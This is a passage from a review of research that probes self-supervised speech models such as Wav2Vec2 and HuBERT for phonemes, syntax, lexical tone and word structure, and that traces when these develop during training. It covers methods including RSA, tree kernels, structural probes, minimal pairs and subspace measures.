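Few recent studies use both. Choi and colleagues compared speech models with MFCC features and spectrograms. *Wave to Syntax* (Shen, Alishahi and colleagues, 2023) followed the other advice from 2020 by using two methods on pooled utterances, but its baselines were word counts and lists of the words in each utterance. Shen and colleagues (2026) compared their probes with a baseline that always guesses the most common label, which is a weak check because a probe can beat it using only information already in the audio. *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech* (de Heer Kloots, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter baseline, a network trained on non-speech sounds.

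Researchers have not settled on pooling whole utterances either. De Heer Kloots and her colleagues averaged the frames within each phoneme, syllable or word, while Shen and colleagues used single frames in 2026. De Heer Kloots's group also preferred measures based on distances and clusters to ordinary probes, citing evidence that probes are less sensitive to changes during training. This evidence agrees with the Tilburg group's findings for single frames of recurrent networks.

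The advice to use several methods has held up, but a second method is a limited check if it uses the same items as the first. In *[b] = [d]* (2026), the success rate of the phoneme analogies rose suddenly in the last layer, while a second measure of consistency usually peaked in the middle layers, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy. Khaous and Wisniewski, however, found that the choice of items can matter more than the choice of measure. RSA and two alternatives ranked their 27 representations almost identically, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.97, though agreement was lower without the untrained networks and an image model. In English, the advantage of trained models over spectral features was only about 0.055, but estimates of it from two random selections of five vowels differed by 0.146 on average. Higy and colleagues had similarly found that RSA and ABX agreed when both used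 the same short segments.

### Phonemes inside and outside a subspace

In May 2026, a group at the University of Edinburgh proposed a more detailed way to describe what a probe finds. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, start from a subspace, a set of directions among the activations that is supposed to represent one property, such as phoneme identity. They split each activation vector into the part inside the subspace and the part outside it, then train new probes on both parts. This gives four measures:

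- Retention is the accuracy with which a probe predicts the property from inside the subspace.
- Leakage is the accuracy with which a probe predicts it from outside.
- Purity is the error rate for another property, such as speaker identity, inside the subspace.
- Interference is the error rate for that other property outside the subspace, once the subspace has been removed.

A good subspace has high retention and purity, and low leakage and interference. Naowarat and colleagues cite the 2020 Tilburg paper as one of several probing studies that did not examine all four properties.

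The researchers tested six ways of choosing the directions in layer 11 of HuBERT, including random choice. The table compares the weights of an ordinary probe with LEACE, a method developed for erasing a property from activations. All figures are percentages. The best possible values come from using the complete activations and from always guessing the most common label.

| Subspace | Retention | Leakage | Purity | Interference |
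|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phonemes, ordinary probe | 87.0 | 85.6 | 93.1 | 22.6 |
| Phonemes, LEACE | 82.6 | 29.6 | 94.3 | 21.2 |
| Phonemes, best possible | 87.8 | 7.8 | 97.3 | 20.1 |
| Speakers, ordinary probe | 47.3 | 63.0 | 73.8 | 12.4 |
| Speakers, LEACE | 48.9 | 54.4 | 88.3 | 12.5 |
| Speakers, best possible | 79.9 | 2.7 | 92.2 | 12.2 |

The first row shows a limit of ordinary probes. The directions that a probe used to identify phonemes kept nearly all the available accuracy, but after Naowarat and colleagues removed them, a new probe still reached 85.6%. HuBERT's activations contain the same phoneme information several times over, including in directions that the first probe did not use. Removing the directions that LEACE found reduced phoneme identification far more and hardly affected speaker identification.

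The speaker subspaces were worse partly because Naowarat and colleagues estimated them from 40 people and tested them on 40 others. With 1,172 speakers and 500 directions, LEACE reached 77.4% retention and 6.9% leakage, but purity fell to 30.2%, meaning the speaker subspace also contained a lot of information about phonemes.

The framework measures separately what a single RSA score combines. A low RSA score may mean that phoneme information is weak or that speaker information is strong, and Higy and colleagues needed an extra classifier to tell which. But Naowarat and colleagues did not include an untrained network. Their random baseline projects the trained model's activations onto random directions. A probe on these projections still identified phonemes with 57.9% accuracy, but speakers with only 7.5%, which shows how widely phoneme information is spread through the trained layer. Finding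 out how much of that information comes from training would require repeating the four measurements on a HuBERT with random weights.

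## Detecting syntax in speech models

A simple probe can predict a phoneme, which is a single label. Syntax is harder to probe because the structure of a sentence is a tree, in which words form phrases and phrases form larger phrases. Predicting a whole tree from a vector takes a program about as complicated as the network under study, which makes it hard to tell whether the structure came from the network or the program. *Correlating neural and symbolic representations of language* (Chrupała and Alishahi, 2019) avoids this problem by using representational similarity analysis (RSA). RSA needs only a similarity score for each pair of items, so it requires a way to measure how similar two trees are but no way to predict them.

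### Counting shared pieces of trees

They used a tree kernel, a method Michael Collins and Nigel Duffy published in 2002. It counts the fragments that two trees have in common. A fragment is a connected piece of a tree, and if it splits a phrase into parts, it must include all of them.

For example, "the apple" is a noun phrase that consists of a determiner and a noun. Its tree has six fragments: the phrase with both words filled in, with only "the", with only "apple" and with neither, plus "the" as a determiner and "apple" as a noun. The tree for "the pear" also has six, and the two trees share three of them. Large trees have more fragments to share, so the count K is scaled by how many each tree shares with itself:

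similarity(T₁, T₂) = K(T₁, T₂) / √(K(T₁, T₁) × K(T₂, T₂))

Here that gives 3 / √(6 × 6) = 0.5.

Part of this score comes from the shared word "the". For English, Chrupała and Alishahi therefore replaced every word in the trees with the same placeholder. "The apple" and "the pear" then have identical trees and a similarity of 1. "The red apple" has 11 fragments, but it shares only the determiner and the noun with "the apple", because its noun phrase has three parts instead of two. Their similarity is 2 / √(6 × 11), or about 0.25. A parameter λ can reduce the weight of larger fragments. The examples so far use λ = 1, which counts all fragments equally. With λ = 0.5, the last similarity rises to 0.38.

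Chrupała and Alishahi's simpler method is ordinary RSA on these tree similarities. Their other method uses regression, which works more like a probe and is less affected by whatever else the activations reflect. They chose 200 reference sentences and measured every other sentence's similarity to each of them, once using the activations and once using the tree kernel. A linear regression then predicts the tree-kernel similarities from the activation similarities. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual values for held-out sentences.

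### A test on arithmetic

To check both methods, Chrupała and Alishahi trained recurrent networks on tasks that determined what the networks had to represent. The inputs were arithmetic expressions such as ((6+2)−(3+7)), calculated modulo 10 so that 3+7 gives 0. One network computed the expression's value, another computed the depth of its tree, and a third rewrote the expression with each operator in front of its numbers. The table shows how well each network's activations matched the trees with λ = 0.5.

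| Network | RSA | Regression version |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | −0.33 | 0.63 |
| Computes the value | 0.01 | 0.61 |
| Computes the tree depth | −0.06 | 0.87 |
| Rewrites the expression | 0.53 | 0.96 |

The rewriting network has to keep the whole structure, and it scored highest on both measures. The network that computes the value needs the structure during the computation but only has to output one number, and it did no better than the untrained network on the regression version.

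Chrupała and Alishahi warn against simply subtracting the untrained network's 0.63 from a trained network's score, because the regression may rely on different information in the two networks, but they recommend the subtraction for plain RSA. They explain the untrained network's negative RSA score by noting that its activations for different expressions are rather similar, while the kernel treats most expressions as very different. This can't be the full explanation, because a correlation ignores differences in averages.

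They then used 2,002 English sentences from the web with hand-annotated trees. The text models were the 24-layer version of BERT and InferSent, a recurrent network trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. With λ = 0.5, the regression version gave 0.70 for BERT's best layer and 0.71 for InferSent, compared with 0.53 and 0.51 for the same networks with random weights. BERT's scores peaked between layers 15 and 22, depending on the measure.

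A bag of words, which records how often each word occurs in a sentence but not the order, reached 0.50 even though the trees no longer contained any words. This is because much of a sentence's structure can be predicted from its words. For example, a sentence with three prepositions probably has three prepositional phrases. Removing the words from the trees therefore doesn't stop a network from scoring well just by recognising words. With λ = 1, where trees must match in larger pieces, the plain RSA score of the bag of words fell to about zero, while BERT's best layer still reached 0.18.

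### From text to speech

The regression version needs only one vector per sentence, so it can be used on speech without locating words in the audio. Shen and colleagues, from Tilburg and Groningen, applied it this way in the 2023 paper *Wave to Syntax*. They had reason to expect some syntax in speech models. A model that has to predict the hidden word "are" in "The pages of the book are torn" can predict the sound better if it represents the subject as plural.

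They tested HuBERT and several relatives of Wav2Vec2:

- the base version of Wav2Vec2, before and after fine-tuning for speech recognition
- a large version with 24 layers, also fine-tuned
- FaST-VGS+, which also learned from pictures
- FaST-VGS, a version that stopped predicting hidden audio once it began learning from pictures

The recordings were 24,592 utterances from LibriSpeech audiobooks and 27,496 spoken image captions. A parser produced syntax trees from the transcripts. BERT served as an upper reference.

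Besides the tree-kernel regression, Shen and colleagues trained a probe to predict the depth of an utterance's syntax tree. Long sentences tend to have deep trees, so a network that represented only length would do fairly well. They compared the probe with predictions from the word count alone and from a bag of words. The bag of words has an advantage because its counts add up to the exact length, so they also gave the probe the word count along with the activations. In the middle layers, this combination predicted tree depth better than the bag of words did.

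So the activations contain useful information beyond length and a list of words, but that information isn't necessarily sentence structure. A bag of words represents "dog" and "cat" as unrelated, whereas a network may have similar activations for all nouns, which would help a probe with words that were rare in its training data. Shen and colleagues conclude that the models encode syntax to a moderate degree and that most of it is tied to particular words.

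The speech models' scores were highest in the middle to deep layers. They were generally below BERT's, but on the tree-kernel test the middle layers came close to the text models. The large Wav2Vec2 did best among the speech models on that test. In the last layers of the base Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT, scores on tree depth fell back to about the level of the first layer. The drop was smaller after fine-tuning. It also appeared in FaST-VGS+ but not in FaST-VGS, which suggests that learning to predict hidden audio causes it.

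The effect of size is less clear. The large Wav2Vec2 scored higher than the base version, but its developers had also fine-tuned it on much more speech. Shen and colleagues had fine-tuned the base version themselves, on the data they used for the tests.

### Recovering the tree from distances between words

The structural probe can show which words in an utterance belong together, which one vector per utterance can't. John Hewitt and Christopher Manning introduced it for text models in 2019. It uses dependency trees, which link each word to the word it depends on. In "The dog chased a cat", "dog" and "cat" are both linked to "chased", "The" to "dog", and "a" to "cat". The distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them, so "The" and "cat" are 3 apart.

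The probe learns a matrix B that transforms the word vectors h so that squared distances match distances in the tree:

‖B(h_i − h_j)‖² ≈ number of links between words i and j

Squared distances suit trees because each link can have its own direction, at right angles to the others. Suppose the transformed vectors are (0, 0) for "dog", (1, 0) for "The" and (0, 1) for "chased". The squared distance is then 1 from "dog" to each of the other two words, and 1 + 1 = 2 between "The" and "chased". These distances equal the number of links between the words in the tree.

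To reconstruct a tree, a program chooses the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. The usual score is the share of correct links. A probe that had learned only word order would link each word to the next one. For "The dog chased a cat", it would get "The"–"dog", "dog"–"chased" and "a"–"cat" right and only "chased"–"a" wrong, scoring 75%. A high score therefore means little until researchers compare it with the score for such a chain.

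De Heer Kloots and colleagues, including Mohebbi and Shen, applied the probe to 2,406 Dutch sentences read by one man, using one averaged vector for each aligned word. Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT models trained on Dutch recovered the trees better than the network trained on non-speech sounds. In Wav2Vec2, the score was highest in layer 7 of 12, where most information about words also peaked. The researchers also compared the results with chains of neighbouring words and found that the scores reflected at least some syntax.

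In *Emergence of Phonemic, Syntactic, and Semantic Representations in Artificial Neural Networks*, Orhan, Diego-Simón and colleagues (2026), a group in Paris, used the structural probe to compare speech and text models directly. They generated synthetic speech from 16,622 English sentences from the web, for which linguists had annotated syntax trees. They ranked the pairs of words by distance and correlated the probe's ranking with the true one, instead of counting correct links. The best layer of the base Wav2Vec2 reached a correlation of 0.76. The text models Pythia and Llama 2 reached 0.81 and 0.82, although they had about 15 and 140 times as many parameters.

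The difference looks small, but word order alone can produce a high correlation here too. In "The dog chased a cat", distances along the chain have a rank correlation of 0.72 with distances in the tree. Consistent with this, models trained on French speech, music or environmental sounds also scored fairly high. Orhan and colleagues found that distances in these models matched a chain about as well as they matched the true tree, whereas distances in the models trained on English speech matched the tree better. This is good evidence that word order doesn't fully explain the English models' scores.

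The same control gave a different result for word meaning. When the probe had to recover the relations between nouns in WordNet, a model trained on French scored 0.13, while the English models of base size or larger scored 0.10 and 0.15. Llama 2 scored 0.42. Orhan and colleagues conclude that the speech models' scores for meaning come mostly from the sound of the words, such as the "dog" in "hunting dog".

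Repeating the analysis with a less accurate aligner lowered the syntactic scores. The comparison is therefore slightly biased against speech models, because errors in locating the words lower their scores.

### Grammatical and ungrammatical sentences

Another method from text research uses minimal pairs, which are two sentences that differ in one word or ending, only one of which is acceptable. In *Layer-wise Minimal Pair Probing Reveals Contextual Grammatical-Conceptual Hierarchy in Speech Representations*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) converted 116,300 such pairs from two text benchmarks to synthetic speech. One pair is "The hospital appreciates Claire" and the unacceptable "The hospitals appreciates Claire". They averaged each layer's activations over the sentence and trained a linear probe to tell acceptable sentences from unacceptable ones.

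The 16 networks tested included self-supervised models, speech recognisers and the speech components of large language models that accept audio. The self-supervised models' accuracy was above 90% on syntax and 80 to 90% on word endings. Their accuracy was only about 60% on sentence pairs that test knowledge of the world, such as whether one boils water with a kettle or a hammer. They matched or beat the speech recognisers in every category, even though they were trained without text.

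That seems to contradict *Wave to Syntax*, where fine-tuning for speech recognition raised the scores, but the two studies made different comparisons. Shen and colleagues compared the same base model with and without fine-tuning, which isolates the effect of learning from transcripts. The study by He and colleagues compared families of models that also differ in design and training data. Its result shows that a model can do well on these pairs without text, but not that text doesn't help.

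The probe may also have needed less grammar than the benchmark suggests. One pair contrasts "Even Suzanne has really joked around" with the unacceptable "Even Suzanne has ever joked around". If "ever" marks the bad sentence in every pair of this type, the probe only has to detect that word. He and colleagues included untrained networks and a network that only compresses audio, and these stayed at chance in their analysis of the moments around the critical word. But neither kind of network recognises words, so they don't rule out this shortcut. Agreement between subject and verb is a better test, because "hospitals" is acceptable with another verb. The lower scores on word endings fit the shortcut explanation.

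He and colleagues also looked at single frames around the word that makes the difference. In the self-supervised models, a probe for syntax did best on frames about half a second before that word began. The researchers suggest that the models anticipate the word from the way speakers blend neighbouring sounds, but such blending mostly affects adjacent sounds, so half a second is long for that. They acknowledge that the frames may also contain information from later in the sentence.

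### Where synthetic voices pause

None of these tests shows that a model uses syntax. One way to find out is to examine a system's output. Unlike the models discussed so far, text-to-speech systems produce speech, and they have to decide where to break a sentence into phrases. People often mark such a break by lengthening the last word before it and then pausing. Pouw, Alishahi and Zuidema (2025), in *A Linguistically Motivated Analysis of Intonational Phrasing in Text-to-Speech Systems*, a collaboration between Amsterdam and Tilburg, measured both signs in the output of Tacotron2, SpeechT5 and Parler-TTS.

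They began with 45 pairs of sentences like these:

- When Roger left the house was dark.
- When Roger left the house it was dark.

The break belongs after "left" in the first sentence and after "house" in the second. The systems produced the break when a comma marked it. Without a comma, they never paused after "left" and only occasionally paused after "house", where such clauses more often end.

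In another 2,592 sentences, whether there should be a break depended on meaning. In "The boy looked at the painting with much enthusiasm", the last phrase describes the looking, and a break after "painting" makes this clear. In "The boy looked at the painting with muted colours", the last phrase describes the painting, so there should be no break. Without commas, the systems produced no break in either case.

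The systems did better on simple sentences from Simple English Wikipedia, such as "Most links are blue but they can be any color". They tended to mark the clause boundary before "but" even without a comma. A comma placed unnaturally after "can" led to a slightly stronger break than the clause boundary did without a comma. Breaks were strongest where a comma and a clause boundary coincided, so the systems combine the two cues.

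Conjunctions such as "but" could explain this result without any syntax. To separate the cues, Pouw and colleagues predicted the length of each pause from punctuation, neighbouring word types, sentence length and syntactic structure. Commas were the strongest predictor for all three systems. Clause boundaries also predicted pause length in SpeechT5 and Parler-TTS, even in sentences without conjunctions. Together, the predictors explained 44% of the variation in Tacotron2's pauses but only 14% in those of the newer Parler-TTS.

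The failures on harder sentences may be partly due to the training data. In a sample of the audiobooks used to train Parler-TTS, prepositions without a preceding pause were almost five times as common as those with one. Pouw and colleagues took about six hours of recordings in which a pause came before a preposition, deleted the commas from the transcripts, and fine-tuned the system on the result. Its pauses became longer, especially where the sentence structure called for a pause. By contrast, fine-tuning on synthetic examples of the "painting" type lengthened the pauses before "with" equally in both kinds of sentence.

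The study has no recordings of people reading the same sentences. In the experiments it cites, speakers mark the difference mainly in conversation, when they want a listener to understand them, and less often when reading aloud. A system trained on audiobooks may therefore be imitating the narrators fairly well.

### Prosody and word identity

Pauses and lengthened words also complicate the tests on speech models. If a recording contains a pause at each clause boundary, a model could represent part of the tree just by detecting the pauses. Synthetic speech doesn't remove this problem. If the voices that Orhan's and He's groups used resemble the three systems above, they also pause at commas and obvious clause boundaries.

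Two findings suggest that prosody (the rhythm, loudness and melody of speech) is not the main source of the scores. The model trained on French received the same recordings, including the pauses, yet its distances matched the syntactic tree no better than a chain of words did. Tanibata and colleagues found that probes could detect pitch and word stress from the earliest stages of training, whereas syntax was the last kind of structure to develop in the Dutch models. If pitch and stress were enough to produce the scores, syntax should have appeared sooner. Neither finding is conclusive, because a French model may be less sensitive to English prosody, and Tanibata and colleagues did not test pauses or the lengthening of words before a break.

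A direct test of whether speech models use prosody would compare recordings with the same words but different phrasing, or remove the pauses and flatten the pitch. He et al. note that their benchmark has no pairs that differ only in intonation. A speech model can legitimately use prosody, as human listeners do, but it could then get a similar score to a text model by using different information.

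Word identity is harder to rule out as an explanation. A model trained on French or music is poor at recognising English words, so its low score can't show whether English models have learned syntax or only vocabulary. A structural probe could do well by learning that "the" usually attaches to a noun shortly after it, which requires only the identity and order of the words. A stricter baseline would train the probe on each word's average vector across all its occurrences, plus the word's position in the sentence. Any advantage of the original vectors over this baseline would have to come from the rest of the sentence or from how the speaker said the word.

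## Effects of training language and training time

In the syntax experiments, the control models were trained on French, music or environmental sounds instead of English. Such controls are useful only if a model's training data affects which properties of language it represents. Lexical tone is a good test of this because only some languages use it.

### Lexical tone

In Mandarin, a syllable's pitch helps determine which word it is. "Ma" means "mother" with a high, level pitch (mā), "hemp" with a rising pitch (má), "horse" with a dipping pitch (mǎ) and "scold" with a falling pitch (mà). Linguists number these tones 1 to 4. By one estimate, more than 60% of the world's languages use tone to some degree. English speakers also vary their pitch, for example to ask a question, but saying "dog" with a different pitch doesn't make it a different word.

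*Encoding of lexical tone in self-supervised models of spoken language* (Shen, Watkins and colleagues, 2024), a collaboration between Tilburg, Amsterdam and Groningen, examines whether five existing models based on Wav2Vec2 encode tone. Three of the models were trained on tonal languages.

| Training language | Tonal | Untranscribed speech (hours) | Transcribed speech for fine-tuning (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
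| English | No | 960 | 960 |
| French | No | 1,000 | None |
| Mandarin | Yes | 1,000 | 178 |
| Vietnamese | Yes | 13,000 | 250 |
| Cantonese | Yes | 2,800 | None |

They ran each model on 30 hours of Mandarin read aloud in a laboratory, averaged the activations over each syllable and trained a linear probe to identify the tone. They trained the probe on 223,851 syllables and tested it on 45,772 others. No phoneme string occurred in both sets, so the probe could not rely on learning which tone usually goes with a given syllable and ignore the pitch.

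For comparison, they trained the same kind of probe on the measured pitch, on MFCC features and on the activations of a Chinese version of BERT. BERT did worst, as it receives only written characters, which don't show the tone. Every layer of every speech model did better than all three baselines, so even the English and French models represented Mandarin tones to a considerable extent. The models trained on tonal languages were more accurate overall, especially in the upper layers, and accuracy dropped sharply in the last layers of the English and French models.

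A speech model can do better than MFCC features without adding information. In 2014, Neville Ryant and colleagues trained a neural network to identify Mandarin tones from MFCC features, and it was wrong only 15.56% of the time. A linear probe can't extract as much from the same features, so the speech models may mainly have made the tones easier for a probe to detect. Shen and colleagues also had no untrained baseline. However, when they trained two further models from scratch, accuracy rose above the pitch and MFCC baselines at around 10,000 steps, which suggests that training contributed.

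The labels were also imperfect because they ignored a pronunciation rule. When one third tone follows another, speakers pronounce the first as a second tone, so "nǐ hǎo" (hello) sounds like "ní hǎo". A probe that correctly detected the rising pitch in "nǐ" would therefore count as wrong.

The results for Vietnamese, which came from a separate set of recordings, were less clear. The Cantonese model did slightly better than the English one, mainly in the later layers, but the Mandarin model did about as well as the English one. Learning one tonal language doesn't necessarily help with another. Shen and colleagues think the most likely reason is that Vietnamese tones depend on voice quality, such as creakiness, as well as pitch. The Cantonese model's small advantage may have nothing to do with tone, because that model had almost twice as many parameters as the others and nearly three times as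 much training speech as the English and Mandarin models.

### Transcription and human listeners

Fine-tuning for speech recognition made tones easier to identify in the Mandarin and Vietnamese models and harder to identify in the English one. This makes sense because tone is needed to choose between the Mandarin characters for "mother" and "horse", but is mostly unnecessary for transcribing English.

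Shen and colleagues also compared models with people. They trained one model on English and one on Mandarin, each for 85,000 steps on about 710 hours of read speech. Non-native listeners often confuse tone 2 with tone 3 and tone 1 with tone 4. Of the six possible pairs of tones, the two models' accuracy differed most on these two. The match is suggestive, but two pairs picked at random would match 1 time in 15, and there was only one model per language.

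The results for consonants are less convincing. English speakers tend to hear the Mandarin consonants written "sh" and "x" as the same sound, and likewise "ch", "zh" and "q", and "s", "z" and "c". If the English model had the same difficulty, it should have done worse than the Mandarin model on all three groups, but the models differed noticeably only on "sh" and "x". Shen and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the models' patterns resemble those of human listeners for both tones and consonants.

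Several studies have found that children become sensitive to tones earlier than to vowels and consonants. Infants learning a non-tonal language also remain sensitive to foreign tones for longer than to foreign consonants. The models' training did not resemble this development, as probes for tones and consonants improved in much the same way.

However, Shen and colleagues saved the models only every 5,000 steps, so they may have missed an early difference. Tanibata and colleagues later tested whether a probe could tell if a speaker's pitch was high or low for that speaker. After only 100 steps, its F1 score was already about 0.74, compared with about 0.5 for guessing, and it never rose above 0.86. Pitch height is simpler than tone, but an early lead in learning pitch could easily disappear within 5,000 steps.

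Other groups agree that the training language matters but differ on how much. In *A layer-wise analysis of Mandarin and English suprasegmentals in SSL speech models*, de la Fuente and Jurafsky (2024) compared English and Mandarin models on Mandarin tone, English word stress and the accents that highlight words in English phrases. Models were better at features that exist in their training language. In *Analyzing the relationships between pretraining language, phonetic, tonal, and speaker information*, Gubian, Krehan and colleagues (2025) tested Wav2Vec2 models trained on four languages. Matching the training language to the test language gave a relatively small advantage for speech sounds and tones, mostly in later layers, and none for identifying speakers. They conclude that how Wav2Vec2 organises its representations is largely independent of the speech it learned from.

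### Dutch, English and 23 languages at once

Dutch shares many speech sounds with English, so learning from Dutch should matter less for Dutch phonemes than learning from Mandarin does for tones. De Heer Kloots, Mohebbi and colleagues (2025), in *What do self-supervised speech models know about Dutch?*, a team from Amsterdam, Tilburg and Nijmegen, tested this with four Wav2Vec2 models of the same design:

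- a new Dutch model, trained on 831 hours of conversations, interviews, news and read speech
- the original English model, trained on 960 hours of audiobooks
- a multilingual model, trained on 100,000 hours of European Parliament recordings in 23 languages, including 4,500 hours of Dutch
- a model trained on 600 hours of non-speech sounds

The researchers used held-out Dutch audiobooks and recordings of face-to-face conversations. For 37 Dutch speech sounds, they trained a probe, ran an ABX test and measured clustering with the silhouette score. For each item, let a be its average distance to the other items in its own group, and b its average distance to those in the nearest other group. The item's score is

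s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A vowel with a = 2 and b = 8 scores (8 − 2) / 8 = 0.75. If the two distances were swapped, it would score −0.75. The reported score is the average over all items.

The researchers calculated these scores in two ways, each using 36 directions among the activations. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the activations vary most, whatever the cause. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) uses the phoneme labels to find the directions that best separate the groups. They found the directions using some speakers and measured the clusters on others.

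The probe and the LDA scores clearly favoured the Dutch model. Its advantage was less clear in the ABX test and the PCA scores, which don't use phoneme labels to choose directions. The researchers suggest that information specific to Dutch phonemes takes up only a small part of the activations, so it has little effect on distances between whole vectors. The Dutch model's advantage was clearer for sounds that English lacks, such as the vowels in "vuur" (fire), "neus" (nose) and "huis" (house).

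This may explain some of the disagreement in earlier research. The studies of tone used trained probes and found an effect of training language. In 2022, Juliette Millet and Ewan Dunbar compared distances between activations and found that training language had little effect on how models distinguish native and foreign phonemes. Method can't explain all of the disagreement, though, since Gubian and colleagues also used probes and found only a small advantage.

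For words, the choice of measure mattered less. The researchers tested 50 common words from a list for Dutch preschoolers, and these formed clearer clusters in the Dutch model with both PCA and LDA. In an RSA comparison, the similarities between words in the Dutch model also agreed best with those in a text model. The researchers suggest that word identity is more prominent in the activations than phoneme identity.

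They then fine-tuned all four models on 78 hours of Dutch read aloud. The table gives the word error rates in percent.

| Model | Read speech, same collection | Audiobooks | Short read sentences | News and phone calls | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 10.4 | 15.4 | 21.0 | 25.2 | 65.6 |
| Multilingual | 12.7 | 23.1 | 34.2 | 37.2 | 78.8 |
| English | 21.5 | 32.3 | 47.9 | 53.1 | 84.4 |
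| Non-speech | 43.5 | 58.6 | 78.4 | 75.7 | 94.9 |

The first three test sets come from the same collections as the Dutch model's training speech, which may have helped it even though the recordings were different. But the Dutch model also did best on the other two. The multilingual model did worse despite having more than five times as much Dutch in its training data, so the amount of Dutch doesn't explain the Dutch model's advantage.

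Speech style may explain part of the advantage. The Dutch model was trained on spontaneous conversation, the English model only on audiobooks and the multilingual model on parliamentary debates. The models' activations also generally differed more for the conversations than for the audiobooks, which is consistent with this explanation. Training a Dutch model on audiobooks alone and comparing it with the English model could separate the effects of language and speech style.

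### The order in which structures appear

In April 2026, De Heer Kloots and the same five colleagues published a study of when such structures develop during training. They trained six models on the 831 hours of Dutch: two Wav2Vec2 models, two HuBERT models from the first round of training and two from the second. The models in each pair differed in their random starting weights. The researchers looked for nine kinds of structure at every 1,000th training step up to 100,000.

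| Structure | Test material | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Acoustics | 1,850 speech sounds | RSA with MFCC features |
| Phonemes | 37 categories, 50 examples each | Clustering |
| Syllables | 100 syllables, 20 examples each | Clustering |
| Syllable types, such as consonant-vowel | 20 types, 100 examples each | Clustering |
| Word forms | 250 words, 10 examples each | Clustering |
| Words that sound alike | 2,326 sets of three | ABX test |
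| Word meaning | 120 words | RSA with a text model's word vectors |
| Parts of speech | 4 categories, 150 examples each | Clustering |
| Syntax | 2,406 sentences | Structural probe |

The clustering scores are silhouette scores along LDA directions. The researchers found the directions using 80% of the examples and computed the scores on the rest. For syllable types and parts of speech, the syllables or words in the test examples did not appear in that 80%, so a model couldn't get a high score for nouns just by recognising particular nouns. This test is stricter than the one Sauter and colleagues used for word meaning.

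The baseline was a Wav2Vec2 model trained on 900 hours of non-speech sounds. It had learned to process audio, unlike a network with random weights, so any advantage of the Dutch models should come from training on speech. The Dutch models did better than this baseline on all nine measures.

In the Wav2Vec2 model that the paper plots in detail, the acoustic score rose sharply during the first 10,000 steps and then changed little. Most of the linguistic scores overtook the baseline at around 10,000 steps, but parts of speech did so only at around 25,000 and syntax at around 50,000. To compare the structures, the researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to each set of scores:

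f(x) = a / (1 + e^(−k(x − b))) + c

Here x is the training step, c the starting level, a the total rise, b the step at which half the rise has happened, and k the steepness. They also marked the step at which each score reached 95% of its maximum.

In Wav2Vec2 and first-round HuBERT, acoustics came first, then phonemes, syllables and words, and finally parts of speech and syntax. The order was generally the same in both models of each pair. The stages overlapped, and the scores for word meaning and for words that sound alike sometimes levelled off before the score for word forms. The models don't finish learning the sounds of words before they start to represent other properties. Orhan and colleagues also found that phonemes came before words and words before syntax, with some overlap.

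The exact order of development is less certain than the curves suggest, because the nine structures required different measures. An RSA score may level off while a clustering score is still rising, even if the information they measure grows at the same rate. The evidence that parts of speech develop late is more convincing, because the researchers measured them the same way as phonemes and word forms. However, the part-of-speech test had only 480 training examples for 768 activations, which could have made a weak early effect hard to detect.

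De Heer Kloots and her colleagues think the order depends mostly on timescale. A phoneme lasts a fraction of a second, while recognising a verb or a subject requires some of the surrounding words. Abstraction from the sound may also matter, but it is hard to separate from timescale because abstract structures tend to span longer stretches of speech.

Tanibata and colleagues argue for abstraction because their English models represented phoneme boundaries much earlier than phoneme identity, even though both concern individual speech sounds. But they also say the difference arises because identity depends more on context, so their result doesn't rule out timescale as an explanation.

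Pitch shows increasing abstraction more clearly. In the fully trained Wav2Vec2, a probe for absolute pitch explained about 92% of the variation in the lowest layers but 68 to 77% in the middle layers. Pitch relative to the speaker's own range, which matters more for recognising tones, was easiest to identify in the middle layers.

### Why second-round HuBERT differs

In second-round HuBERT, the learning curves ran more in parallel, and the last layers kept more information about phonemes, syllables and word forms. The difference is in the labels, which in the second round come from layer 6 of the first-round model rather than from MFCC features. Predicting category labels can't alone explain the result, since first-round HuBERT does so too and behaved much like Wav2Vec2.

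Huo and Dunbar (2025) had already reached this conclusion for English in *Iterative refinement, not training objective, makes HuBERT behave differently from wav2vec 2.0*. They built a version of HuBERT that, like Wav2Vec2, has to pick the right answer from a set of candidates. They trained this version and the ordinary HuBERT for two rounds of 250,000 steps each and measured how strongly combinations of activations correlated with phonemes, words and speakers.

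The two versions gave similar results, but the results differed between rounds. In the first round, the score for words peaked at about 0.60 in layers 6 and 7, then fell almost to its initial level. In the second round, it peaked at about 0.66 in layer 9 and fell much less. A Wav2Vec2 model trained for 500,000 steps resembled the first-round models, so the longer total training doesn't explain the change. However, the last layers represented speakers less well after each round.

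Huo and Dunbar's explanation is based on the training labels. A first-round model predicts groups of MFCC features, which don't match phonemes or words, so it has to return to acoustic detail in its last layers. Its middle layers are more abstract. The second-round labels come from the activations of those middle layers, so the new model benefits from keeping linguistic information up to the end.

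In the second round of training, HuBERT learns more than the labels contain. In the Dutch study, second-round HuBERT's best scores were higher than first-round HuBERT's on every measure except acoustics. These measures included parts of speech and syntax, on which layer 6 of the first-round model had done no better than the non-speech baseline. Perhaps representing which words are likely to come next helps a model predict labels that reflect phonemes. Scores for parts of speech, meaning and syntax peaked before the last layers and then declined, presumably because the labels contain little information about them.

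### Training to 200,000 steps

Most scores levelled off before 100,000 steps. To see whether more training would help, the researchers continued to 200,000 steps with both Wav2Vec2 models and one second-round HuBERT. They left out the other HuBERT because its training became unstable. Most scores barely changed, and only the syntax score rose consistently, so longer training may mainly improve how the models relate words to one another. Orhan and colleagues trained their Wav2Vec2 for 400,000 steps, which may be one reason its syntax scores came close to those of text models.

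Speech recognition accuracy also levelled off. The researchers fine-tuned copies of the models saved at different training steps and tested them on Dutch news and phone calls. One Wav2Vec2 model's word error rate was 84% after 1,000 steps, 68% after 10,000, 32% after 100,000 and 30% after 200,000. The HuBERT model's was 25% after 100,000 steps and 26% after 200,000.

The study was observational, so the order of learning doesn't show that the models need to recognise words before they can learn syntax. To test this, De Heer Kloots and her colleagues suggest suppressing information about word forms during training and checking whether syntax still develops.

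All the test recordings for the nine measures came from one man reading audiobooks. This kept differences between speakers from distorting the scores, but it leaves open whether the results hold for other voices or for conversation. The study also didn't include models trained on another language, so it can't show which findings depend on learning from Dutch in particular.

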